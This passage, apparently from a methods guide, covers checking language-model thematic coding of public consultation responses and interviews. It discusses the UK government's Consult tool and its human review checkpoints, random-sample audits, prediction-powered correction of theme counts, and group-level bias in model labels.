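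Public comments often contain several arguments, and different models may pick different ones as the main point. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed US rule about the food that shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified support or opposition about 93% to 96% of the time. But all four identified the same main argument for only 18 comments, and for 78% of the comments they identified three or four different ones. When a convenience-store worker complained that the rule would make perishable food go to waste, GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but a department that used only one model would see only one of them.

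Agreement rose to 30% when the models had to choose from 17 expert-written categories. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. This is partly right, but a fixed list also removes differences in wording that do not matter. The themes' accuracy against people's labels still ranged from 41% for Mistral Medium to 70% for Gemini.

Human annotators can flatten comments too. One trainee dietitian supported the rule because many families could not eat healthily "due to financial limitations" and poor access to food. A human annotator first labeled this comment "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people". After seeing the models' labels and quotations, the annotator decided this was too narrow and changed it to "Proposal improves population health outcomes", which no longer mentions the families the comment was about.

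Something similar could have happened in the software-engineering study. Martinez Montes and colleagues used o3-mini for coding, Claude Sonnet 4 to find themes within each interview and Gemini 2.5 Pro to merge the themes across interviews. Three evaluators then scored the nine resulting themes on an eight-criterion rubric. The strongest theme, "The Team as a Protective Sanctuary", had a median score of 3 or 4 out of 4 on every criterion. The weakest, "Supportive Organizational Infrastructure and Leadership", scored 1 for both its central concept and the clarity of its boundaries.

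The evaluators suggested making the weak theme part of another, "Detrimental Culture of Organizational Minimalism and Disconnect". Both themes concern employers, so combining them would make the list tidier. But unless someone also changed the main heading, accounts of supportive managers would appear under a theme about a harmful culture.

### What the models found

Models also generate codes that people miss. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, 36 of the 137 codes GPT-4o generated were reasonable ideas missing from the human codebook. The model also applied the code "excitement" to several long passages in which students described features they would like. The human coders had not, but when they reread the passages, they agreed that many did sound excited.

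Another 58 of the 137 codes were illogical or had no support in the transcript, so a reviewer would have to reject about eight codes for every five new ideas.

Some codes that only the AI produced cover topics the human analysts had coded elsewhere or chosen to leave out. Parkington and colleagues found that only GPT-4o had a code for ethical considerations, but the human team had a similar code for a sixth research question that was not part of the comparison. In the fistula study, only Versa had a code for multiple surgeries. Pechilis and colleagues had left it out because the women did not always say which operation they meant and the main study collected surgical histories separately. It is worth asking the human analysts why a code is missing before concluding that they overlooked the topic.

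### A procedure for reviewing themes

A reviewer who starts with the finished themes will mostly check whether they sound plausible. The order below lets the reviewer form a view of the inputs first.

| Step | Errors it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a random set of inputs and write down the concerns in them before seeing any themes. | Missing concerns, lost implications, and personal experiences recast as system problems | Concerns too rare to appear in the set |
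| 2. Compare these notes with the longlist, then compare the longlist with the final themes. | Concerns lost during theme generation or the final merge | Concerns absent from both the notes and the longlist |
| 3. Turn each theme into a claim and search all the inputs for counterexamples. | Opposed views within one theme, and claims that are too broad | Objections in words that the search does not cover |
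| 4. Read the inputs that fit no theme. | Rare concerns | Rare concerns that the model placed in a large theme |
| 5. Score each theme on a rubric. | Vague names, unclear boundaries and weak evidence | Themes that nobody proposed |

For the first step, 100 inputs is a practical number to start with when the answers are short. *In your own words* reports that researchers read 100 for each topic. For long interviews, a few complete transcripts will be more useful than 100 isolated passages, because implied meaning often depends on the surrounding conversation.

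In the second step, the reviewer should record whether each candidate theme on the longlist was kept, which theme it was merged into, or why it was dropped.

In the fourth step, an empty list of inputs without a theme does little to show that the themes are complete, because a model may never use the option of leaving an input without one. This happened with the "Other" label in the UK government's Consult tool. Reviewers can find more inputs to read by looking at where models disagree. In Najera and colleagues' study, the four models, using the experts' categories, chose three or four different themes for each of 156 comments and disagreed about whether another 110 expressed support or opposition. One person could read these 266 comments, about a fifth of the total, but they would not include a comment that every model misread in the same way.

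A reviewer might also ask a model which viewpoints are missing. In *DOCKET* (2026), models that wrote their own comments on proposed US regulations mostly made the claims typical of government and industry, and rarely made those of unions, advocates or individuals, even when the prompt assigned them a persona. Writing a comment differs from reviewing a list of themes, but a model's suggestions about missing views could have the same gaps.

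The rubric from the software-engineering study is a good basis for the fifth step. Its eight criteria cover a theme's central concept, relevance, boundaries, evidence, definition, name, contribution to the analysis and subthemes. But the top score for evidence requires data that are "diverse yet coherent", which could favor themes that leave out people who disagree. A ninth criterion could be whether the definition reports any disagreement among the inputs.

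### A merger that hides a disagreement

Suppose the bus company puts its question to 1,000 residents, and the model reports a theme called "Better-placed stops", with the definition "Passengers want the company to review where buses stop". It contains 60 answers, including these four:

| Answer | Theme on the longlist |
|---|---|
| "The nearest stop is a mile from our estate." | Stops too far away |
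| "Put one outside the health centre." | Stops too far away |
| "It stops every 200 yards. I can cycle faster." | Too many stops |
| "Cut half the stops on Mill Road and I'd take it to work." | Too many stops |

All the quotations are genuine, and all four people wrote about where buses stop. But a manager who read the definition might well add stops, which would make the journey even slower for the last two.

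A reviewer who began with 100 random answers would expect about six to be about stops, and would probably notice that they disagreed. The longlist confirms this, with 36 answers under "Stops too far away" and 24 under "Too many stops". The reviewer then writes down the claim a manager might take from the theme, "Passengers want more stops", searches for answers that contradict it, and finds the same 24. On the rubric, the theme scores well for the amount of evidence but badly for its central concept, because the answers share a subject but not a view.

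Combining the answers by formula would not necessarily help. Of the 60 people, 36 said "more stops" and 24 said "fewer stops", so a rule that minimises disagreement with the answers would choose "more stops" and leave out the other side. Scoring the answers as +1 and −1 gives an average of 0.2, or mild support for more stops, which none of the 60 people expressed.

The reviewer could restore the two original themes or rewrite the definition to say, "Passengers disagree about the number of stops. Thirty-six want a stop closer to where they live or need to go, and 24 want fewer stops and a faster journey." The reviewer could then check which routes the two groups use. If the requests for new stops come from outlying estates and the complaints about slow journeys all concern Mill Road, the company may be able to satisfy both groups.

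## Two human checkpoints in a government consultation tool

Consult is the UK government's tool for finding and counting themes in responses to public consultations. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers and researchers inside government, designed it so that people check its work twice. Policy staff first approve the list of themes, a step called theme sign-off. Later they review the themes the model has assigned to individual answers. The Incubator has tested both checkpoints on live consultations and published a good deal about what people changed.

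### Six tasks for the model

In DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from May 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists six tasks, all of which GPT-4o performs:

1. **Question expansion.** The model rewrites the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own, using background from the consultation document.
2. **Sentiment analysis.** It labels each answer as for or against the proposal.
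3. **Topic generation.** It reads the answers in batches, sorted by those labels, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. **Topic condensation.** It merges the lists from all the batches into a much shorter one.
5. **Topic refinement.** It rewords the themes in neutral language.
6. **Topic mapping.** It assigns each answer to zero, one or more themes and gives a reason.

Sign-off comes after the fifth task, and the second review comes after the sixth.

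The fifth task risks hiding disagreement. In the bus survey, "Stops too far away" and "Too many stops" both take a position, so neutral wording might turn them both into something like "Number of stops". The labels from the second task can separate the two sides again, but only if the question contains a proposal that people can support or oppose, and "What would make you use the bus more often?" doesn't contain one.

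### Signing off the themes

The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, with about 2,000 respondents and six questions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) does not name the model tested, but DSIT listed GPT-4o two months later.

Four policy officials took part in sign-off. For each question, they received Consult's proposed themes, the longlist from before the final condensation, and three example answers per theme. They found three examples too few, so the Incubator raised the number to ten. The officials discussed which themes to merge, split, add or reword. An engineer then updated the list, used Consult to keep the wording neutral and find new examples, and sent the list back to the officials for another round. This continued until everyone agreed.

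The officials liked the first version of the themes, which one called a "useful starting point", but found the process exhausting. It took longer than they had expected, and they had too little time with the engineers. Every change produced new versions of several documents, and each round was as hard as the one before. They also knew they could not edit the themes after sign-off, so they felt the list had to be perfect, which is difficult to achieve before anyone has seen how the themes work on real answers.

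Some of the officials' edits drew on knowledge the model was unlikely to supply. Consult had proposed one theme for all protected characteristics, the traits such as age and disability that equality law covers. The officials split it into a theme for each characteristic because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform.

By the end, though, they thought they had changed the themes too much. While reviewing the mapping, they had labelled many answers "Other" because no theme on the approved list seemed to fit. When they rechecked those answers, they often found that the original longlist had covered them. They felt they had spent most of their time "tweaking around the edges" and advised other departments to trust Consult's themes more and change them less.

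This is evidence against some kinds of human intervention, because well-informed people worked hard on the list and, by their own account, much of that work was unnecessary. It is less clear that their edits caused the gaps. The longlist predates Consult's final condensation, so the model may have removed some of the missing themes. In that case, the officials' mistake was failing to restore them. Makinson and colleagues do not separate the two causes. They also did not map the same answers to the unedited list, which would have shown whether the edits helped or did harm.

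Both explanations suggest that officials should spend less time on wording and start by checking the longlist for concerns dropped from the shorter list. The Incubator has since moved in this direction. In an evaluation it published in August 2025, policy staff chose themes from the longlist and could revise them after a first round of mapping.

### Reviewing the mapping

For the second checkpoint, six reviewers divided the Scottish answers between them. They saw each answer beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed the ticks where necessary. They always saw the model's labels before making their own judgement.

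Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each answer and averaged the scores. If Consult assigns themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.80. The average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left 60% of the mappings unchanged. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

The median review took 23 seconds. Answers reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 12 seconds. That leaves a similar amount of time to compare the answer with a list of 10 to 18 themes. This is enough to check the themes Consult has ticked, but not much to find any it missed. Reviewers spent longer on longer answers, which Makinson and colleagues reasonably take as a sign of care, but this does not show that reviewers found every missing theme.

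Consult and the reviewers differed most on answers that fitted no theme. Consult could label these "Other" if the answer gave a reason missing from the list, or "No Reason Given" if the answer gave none. Consult used "Other" 47 times, and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so they had found a reason where Consult found none.

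Not all of the 793 answers raise new concerns. Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" because they had overlooked a suitable theme, or because they had a negative answer that may not have fit the neutral themes. Even so, a department relying on Consult to find every unusual response would have received only 47 answers.

### Whether the corrections changed the findings

Makinson and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' changes had a "negligible impact" on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than the exact counts. In a May 2025 press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the UK government told the public that the results were "nearly identical". The evaluation gives full counts for Question 2, with letters in place of the theme names.

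| Theme | Consult's count (rank) | Removed by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Final count (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 (1) | 84 | 16 | 250 (2) |
| B | 277 (2) | 18 | 70 | 329 (1) |
| C | 109 (3) | 2 | 35 | 142 (3) |
| D | 61 (5) | 13 | 14 | 62 (6) |
| E | 68 (4) | 11 | 17 | 74 (4) |
| F | 53 (6) | 11 | 29 | 71 (5) |
| G | 41 (7) | 5 | 21 | 57 (7) |
| H | 11 (9) | 0 | 1 | 12 (9) |
| I | 16 (8) | 3 | 8 | 21 (8) |
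| J | 6 (10) | 1 | 5 | 10 (10) |

No theme moved more than one place, but A and B swapped first and second place. Consult had A ahead by 41 answers, and after the review B was ahead by 79. A report that named A as the most common theme would have been wrong by the reviewers' count. The average movement for this question, 0.4 places, gives this swap the same weight as the one between D and F in fifth and sixth place.

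The swap hardly matters if the published report simply describes A and B as the two main themes, but it matters more if a minister responds to the most common concern first.

A theme's rank can also stay the same despite large corrections. Theme C stayed third although its count rose by 30%. Theme D's count rose by only one because 14 additions offset 13 removals.

Question 2 also had the smallest change in ranking. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places. Those moves may be trivial, since a few answers can reorder themes that hardly anyone mentioned, but the evaluation doesn't include the counts needed to check. The effect on rankings was small on average, but "negligible" is too strong a word because a different theme came first on Question 2, the only question with published counts.

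The errors are concentrated in certain themes, which makes them easier to fix. Theme A accounts for more than half of the removals on Question 2, and Theme B for nearly a third of the additions. Someone who read 50 of the answers Consult had placed under Theme A would have rejected about 13 on average, enough to show that the definition needed work before the full mapping.

### Comparing Consult with people

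The Scottish reviewers worked alone, so their corrections don't show how often two people would have disagreed. In an earlier test, completed in November 2024, the Incubator had two policy advisers each label 200 answers to each of three questions from an old consultation. A senior adviser decided which themes were correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's decisions 62% of the time, and the two policy advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time.

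Consult agreed with the supervisor about as often as the two advisers agreed with each other, which was only 62% of the time. But it scored lower than both advisers on the standard the Incubator had chosen, so DSIT is generous in describing it as comparable to one of them.

The advisers seem to have labelled the answers from scratch. They were asked to identify themes, and they made 29 procedural errors in 1,200 responses, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. Someone correcting boxes that Consult had already ticked would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

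Later results look better for Consult. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used it in 2025 and compared it with two groups of reviewers. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult's agreement with the two groups, and 0.74 for the groups' agreement with each other. It presents Consult as at least as accurate as people.

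These reviewers also saw the model's labels first. According to the summary on the Incubator's *Insights* page, they left Consult's suggestions unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. An evaluation of a separate tool at the Department for Transport calls this kind of test "non-blind". Experiments on anchoring give reason to expect that people accept some labels they would not have chosen themselves.

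The comparison would favour Consult even if the reviewers corrected every error they noticed, because when two people separately edit the same draft, their versions will usually be closer to the draft than to each other. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, one reviewer adds C, and another adds D. Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.80 with Consult but only 0.67 with the other reviewer. Consult appears to agree with the reviewers better than they agree with each other, even though both found its labels incomplete.

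The Water Commission figures fit this explanation. At least one group gave the same mapping as Consult for 83% of responses. If one group left 64% unchanged and the other 69%, both must have left the same 50% or so unchanged (64 + 69 − 83). The two groups agreed with each other on 55%, so nearly all the agreement between people came from responses on which both groups had accepted Consult's labels. The press release contrasts the 83% with the 55%, but the 83% counts a match with either group. The figures comparable to the 55% are 64% and 69%, which each measure one group's agreement with Consult.

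### The largest evaluation

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers about reforms to disability benefits. In the first phase, two people reviewed each of 17,000 answers. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second phase one person reviewed each of the remaining 70,738 answers. In both phases the reviewers started from Consult's labels.

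| Test | Saw Consult's labels first? | Consult and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old consultation, 2024 | Apparently not | 62% identical to the supervisor | 62% identical; 70% to 73% with the supervisor |
| Scottish Government, 2025 | Yes | F1 0.76; 60% identical | Not measured |
| Water Commission, 2025 | Yes | F1 0.79 and 0.82; 64% to 69% identical | F1 0.74; 55% identical |
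| DWP, 2025 | Yes | F1 0.816; 73% identical (second phase) | F1 0.710; 65% identical (first phase) |

The Incubator for AI concludes that agreement was higher between Consult and reviewers than among the reviewers themselves. But the two DWP scores come from different phases, so the higher one may partly reflect better themes.

A smaller test within the same evaluation, covering answers submitted through a campaign website, suggests how much the phase can matter. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86. Its mapping is unlikely to have improved that much without a change in the themes or in how people reviewed. When everyone judged the same answers in the same phase, Consult did slightly worse than people, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The low first-phase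 scores show that reviewers will change many labels if they think the labels are wrong.

Reviewers in the second phase marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above", meaning that the answer made a point the list did not cover. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers had added "Other" to 14% of answers. Choosing from the longlist may explain part of the improvement, though the topic and the instructions also differed. The Incubator for AI takes the 4.5% as reassurance that the list included every common theme. That is reasonable, but about 3,200 answers still made a point missing from the list. Only the reviewers could use this label. Without them, Consult could at most have left an answer with no theme.

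The DWP evaluation also tested whether Consult worked less well for disabled people. F1 was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not, and reviewers used "None of the above" for 4.4% of answers from each group. This is good evidence against a large difference in mapping between the two groups. The evaluation did not test other characteristics, such as ethnicity or first language.

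Rankings were steadier than in Scotland, with themes moving half a place on average and three places at most. But the Incubator for AI left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### What the Water Commission did with the results

According to the government's press release, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds each, they could check about 3,400 answers in that time. The summary by the Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that reviewers compared Consult's output with their own judgement on a sample.

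Of the 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through four campaigns. The Commission's staff considered two of these separately because their responses did not follow the official questionnaire. One consisted of 970 copies of a single template. Policy experts also individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, which was a sensible use of limited time because those documents contained detailed evidence. But members of the public who filled in the questionnaire probably could not count on a person reading their responses, as a regulator could.

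The published percentages are more precise than the mapping can support. When the Independent Water Commission asked people for their most important outcome, 361 chose "other" and explained why. The third, fourth and fifth most common themes in their answers were climate resilience (11%), holistic water management (10%) and regulation and accountability (9%). One percentage point is about four answers, and the Scottish reviewers changed several times that many for most of the themes in Question 2. A full review could easily change the order of these three themes.

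A consultation report also includes more than counts. For the government's Digital Inclusion Action Plan, which received 800 responses, *Insights* reports that the software helped staff identify the main themes faster, but they still had to read every response to write the full report.

### Consult in 2026

Consult is still a pilot, but it has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's roadmap for digital services. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand already exceeds capacity, and the government opened a waiting list in July (*Consult*, 2026).

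The published evidence on Consult is out of date. In September 2026 the Incubator's *Site Map* listed four evaluations of the tool, all from 2025. Its project page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, still cited the Scottish results, including the "negligible impact" on rankings. Current models may well map answers better than these results show. Even so, departments joining in 2027 will need newer tests, preferably with some reviewers who cannot see Consult's labels.

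They will also have to decide how much to check. The Scottish officials did not want to review every answer again, but they did not trust unchecked output. Another of the Incubator's pages, *Consult*, estimates that central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year and that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days. At the DWP median of 19 seconds, reviewing all 23 million would take about 16,000 days. The true figure would be higher, because long answers raise the average above the median and sign-off also takes time. Even if it took twice as long, full review would save more than half the time now spent. The government's stated aim of saving all 75,000 days would leave no time for checking.

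Public support may depend on that choice. For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, 144 members of the public discussed Consult in 18 small groups. They strongly supported it, and one thing they welcomed was human oversight of its work.

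## Checking a sample and correcting the counts

A team that can't read every answer can still measure how far off a model's counts are by having people code a random sample. Suppose the bus company now has 5,000 answers, and a model has assigned them themes from an approved list. The number of answers people should read depends on whether the company wants to find themes missing from the list or count the themes already on it.

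### What a random sample can find

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. The first 400 answers to arrive are not a random sample, because a campaign group may have sent half of them in one weekend.

If a share $p$ of all answers mention a concern, the chance that a random sample of $n$ answers contains no mention of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Share of answers that mention the concern | Sample of 100 misses it | Sample of 300 misses it | Sample of 1,000 misses it |
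|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a concern at least once, a team needs to read roughly $3/p$ answers, where $p$ is the share of people who raise it. That means 300 answers for a concern that one person in 100 raises, but 3,000 for a concern that one in 1,000 raises, so the bus company might as well read all 5,000 to find the rarer one. Even then, the reader has to recognise that a single mention of a broken wheelchair ramp matters.

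The company could look for rare concerns more efficiently with targeted checks, such as searching for words like "fell" and "ramp" or reading every answer that the model could not categorize. But the model's error rate on answers picked because they look unusual may differ from its rate on the rest, so estimating a count requires random selection.

### Correcting a count

The model flags 600 of the 5,000 answers, or 12%, as complaints about late buses. Two people then code 400 randomly chosen answers without seeing the model's labels and settle their disagreements.

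| | Model flags it | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find a complaint | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| People do not | 8 | 328 | 336 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The model missed 24 complaints and wrongly flagged 8 answers, so it undercounted by 16 in 400. The corrected share is

$$12\% + \frac{24 - 8}{400} = 16\%$$

This raises the estimate from 600 complaints to 800.

To find the margin of error, give each sampled answer a score of +1 if the model missed a complaint, −1 if it wrongly flagged one and 0 if it was right. The scores average 0.04, and their standard deviation is

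$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{400} - 0.04^2} = 0.28$$

The 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times 0.28 / \sqrt{400}$, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 13.3% to 18.7% and excludes the model's original 12%.

The company could also ignore the model and use only the people's labels. People found complaints in 64 of 400 answers, which is again 16%, but the interval is wider, at 12.4% to 19.6%. They would have to code about 690 answers to match the narrower interval without the model. Using the model's labels therefore saves them about 290 readings, or nearly ten hours at two minutes each.

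This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that its intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the model works. A poor model makes the interval wider but does not bias the estimate. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) gives a version for counting texts. This version treats the 5,000 answers as a sample from a larger population, so it includes an extra term that widens the bus company's interval to 13.1% to 18.9%. The company can leave this term out if it only wants to describe the answers it received. The term is not enough for describing all residents, because people who choose to answer a survey are rarely a random sample of residents.

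With a very inaccurate model, the corrected interval could be wider than the one from the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the model gets. For a count, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share that people found and $\bar{f}$ is the share that the model flagged. When $\lambda$ is 0, the model has no influence, and when it is 1, the formula gives the basic correction. The best $\lambda$ for the bus survey is about 0.77, which narrows the interval only slightly, to 13.4–18.6%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) gets more from the same human sample by keeping the model's probability for each label instead of a yes or no.

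*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample size in advance. In the bus survey, a margin of two percentage points would take about 750 human-coded answers with the model's help and 1,290 without it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts code 5% to 10% of the material, but the margin depends mainly on the number of answers coded, not their share of the total. Coding 5% of 5,000 answers (250) gives a margin of 3.5 points, while coding 5% of 100,000 (5,000) gives a margin of 0.8 points, which is more precise than most surveys need.

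The same 400 hand-read answers can correct the count for every theme, as long as people code them for all the themes. They are much less useful for small groups. If 40 of the 400 answers came from wheelchair users, the margin of error for that group would be about nine points.

### Why checking the flagged answers is not enough

Checking only the answers the model flagged takes less work, but it can make the count less accurate. If the bus company read all 600 flagged answers, it would expect to find about 500 real complaints (83%), and a reviewer might reduce the count to 500. But about 300 more complaints are among the 4,400 answers the model did not flag, so the correct count is about 800.

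Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found the same problem in 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements, which a 7-billion-parameter language model had labelled as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote ones, so a check of the flagged advertisements would have been reassuring.

The remote jobs the model missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The model tended to catch short advertisements that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. Using the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs. After correction, the difference was about 15%. Having the model label more advertisements would not have helped, because it would have kept missing the same kind of job.

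Claude did the first reading of the audit sample, and Farahat made or settled every decision, so the standard for the correction depends partly on another model. The evidence also comes from a single dataset, and Farahat shows that wrong flags can matter more than misses when errors are random and the category is rare. A team can find out which kind of error it has by running a small pilot that includes both flagged and unflagged items.

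Researchers still have good reasons to check extra flagged answers. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI scenarios affect people's sense of policy risks, a model applied one code to 10.3% of responses. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 responses with that code, too few to measure agreement precisely. The researchers drew 100 responses at random and chose the other 100 from random and flagged responses, shuffled together. They reported agreement for the random 100 separately, which matters because the full 200 did not resemble the whole set.

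A team that wants to use such a mixture to correct a count has to weight it. Suppose the bus company checks 200 flagged answers and 200 unflagged ones. It would expect to find about 33 wrong flags and 14 misses. Simply subtracting one from the other would lower the count to about 7%. But each flagged answer in the sample represents three answers, while each unflagged one represents 22:

$$12\% + \frac{(14 \times 22) - (33 \times 3)}{5000} \approx 16\%$$

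*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which applies this kind of weighting to regressions. Regressions estimate how an outcome varies with other characteristics. The method works with any sampling plan that gives every item a known, nonzero chance of selection. Checking only flagged answers doesn't meet this requirement, because unflagged answers have no chance of being selected.

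The even split is a poor choice for this count, though. Its margin is about 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random 400, because it puts too little of the reading where most of the uncertainty lies. It is better suited to testing the definition of a rare theme. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) provides worked examples of both correction methods in free software, so a team need not program the formulas itself.

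### Errors that the correction leaves in place

Both methods treat the people's labels as the truth. If the readers misunderstand a theme, the correction moves the model's count towards their mistake.

The same thing happens when the codebook leaves something out. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how protests affect an outcome such as votes against the government. In the simulation, peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent ones had a strong negative effect. The complete codebook excluded violent events, while the incomplete one did not mention violence. Each of 250 runs combined 10,000 model labels with 1,000 expert labels using design-based supervised learning. The corrected estimates were right on average with the complete codebook but wrong with the incomplete one. A more accurate model made the wrong estimates more consistent but no closer to the truth.

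In the bus survey, the codebook might not say whether "no Sunday bus" belongs under "A more dependable service". If two readers happened to agree, the count could have a narrow interval and a manager would still misunderstand it. Halterman and Keith suggest testing a codebook by having two experts apply it independently. They expect near-perfect agreement, which is realistic for late buses but not for many interview themes. They limit their argument to tasks with one right answer, which excludes reflexive analysis because it has no true count to recover.

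The team also needs to measure errors on different answers from those it used to improve the prompt. Otherwise, the model may do better on the test answers than on the rest. *The As-If Machine* calibrated its coding on three sets of 20 answers, left all 60 out of the final test, and fixed the codebook before the human coding began.

### How uncorrected labels change conclusions

Errors in counts become more serious when a team compares groups. Suppose 20% of younger passengers and 20% of older ones complain about late buses, but the model catches 90% of the younger group's complaints and 60% of the older group's. The team would report complaint rates of 18% and 12%, although the true rates are equal.

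Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this kind when language models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees and Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 detailed definitions and four examples for each of 19 codes, and asked the models to explain their reasoning.

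All three models applied most of the codes too often. The sociologists found secular hopes, such as living with dignity, about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but ChatGPT found them about three times as often. The errors also varied with characteristics such as refugee status and gender. ChatGPT found low educational ambitions more often among parents whose eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists did not. The sociologists found low ambitions more often among refugees than hosts, a difference missing from ChatGPT's labels.

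Small classifiers that the researchers trained on the sociologists' codes did better, with an average F1 of 0.54 compared with ChatGPT's 0.41, and their errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. In the journal version of the paper, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) again advise considering such a classifier, since a team needs human codes anyway to find out whether a language model is biased. The 2023 test used models that are now old and worked from machine translations, so the error rates probably don't apply to current models. But a more accurate model could still make most of its errors in one group's answers, so a team that plans to compare groups should check a sample from each.

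Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three annotators in a drug study where the true effect was 1.0. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which reduced the estimate to about 0.62. The other two were more accurate, but their systematic errors led to more misleading estimates.

In the largest test, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with human labels and then with each model's labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

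GPT-4o, the best of the models, found a statistically significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Baumann and colleagues weighted the two kinds of case equally and put GPT-4o's overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31%. The risk for the smallest models was about 50%.

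The study uses "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intends them. A researcher who tried every model and prompt in the study could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. A team can guard against this by choosing its model and prompt before it sees the results and by reporting every combination it tried.

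Some of the 31% arises because the test is strict, treating results just above and just below the significance threshold as opposite conclusions. Error rates were close to 70% near that threshold, though errors also occurred when differences were large. A bus company that reports a share with a margin of error faces less risk than a researcher who has to decide whether a difference is real.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) are much more positive in *GPT as a measurement tool*. They compared OpenAI's GPT models with people on more than 1,000 labelling tasks and found the models accurate and generally indistinguishable from human raters. They also found that prompt wording made little difference. Two of the three did this work at OpenAI, which sells the models, but the range of tasks makes the result hard to dismiss.

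The two findings are compatible, because a model can match people on most items and still make errors that differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare. In Baumann and colleagues' study, too, prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, although rewording could change individual conclusions. Asirvatham and colleagues themselves warn that noisy labels can bias estimates unless researchers correct them.

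In Baumann and colleagues' tests, correction reduced false differences to about the intended 5%, but it increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false differences to around 10%, and 1,000 human labels gave the lowest overall risk. Results differed little whether people coded random texts or those with the lowest model confidence.

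This seems to conflict with the bus survey, where the model's labels made the estimate more precise. The benefit depends on how accurately the model labels the theme, and detecting a difference between two groups takes more data than estimating one share. Halterman and Keith consider it an open question which correction method to use for small samples. For a published count, a team can calculate the interval with and without the model's labels to see whether they helped.

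### A pilot on six interviews

Sampling formulas help little with long interviews, where a team may worry more about poor interpretation than a wrong count. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* describes a pilot that researchers ran before using GPT-4o on 167 interviews about diabetes care, totalling 1.3 million words. The interviews came from 12 US community health centres, and the researchers wanted to use them to improve a programme for changing how such centres work.

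One researcher first coded two interviews by hand for an easy code (access to transport) and a harder one (team-based care). This revealed knowledge that the code definitions left out. For example, the researcher counted health education as team-based care when staff provided it together, although the definition did not mention education.

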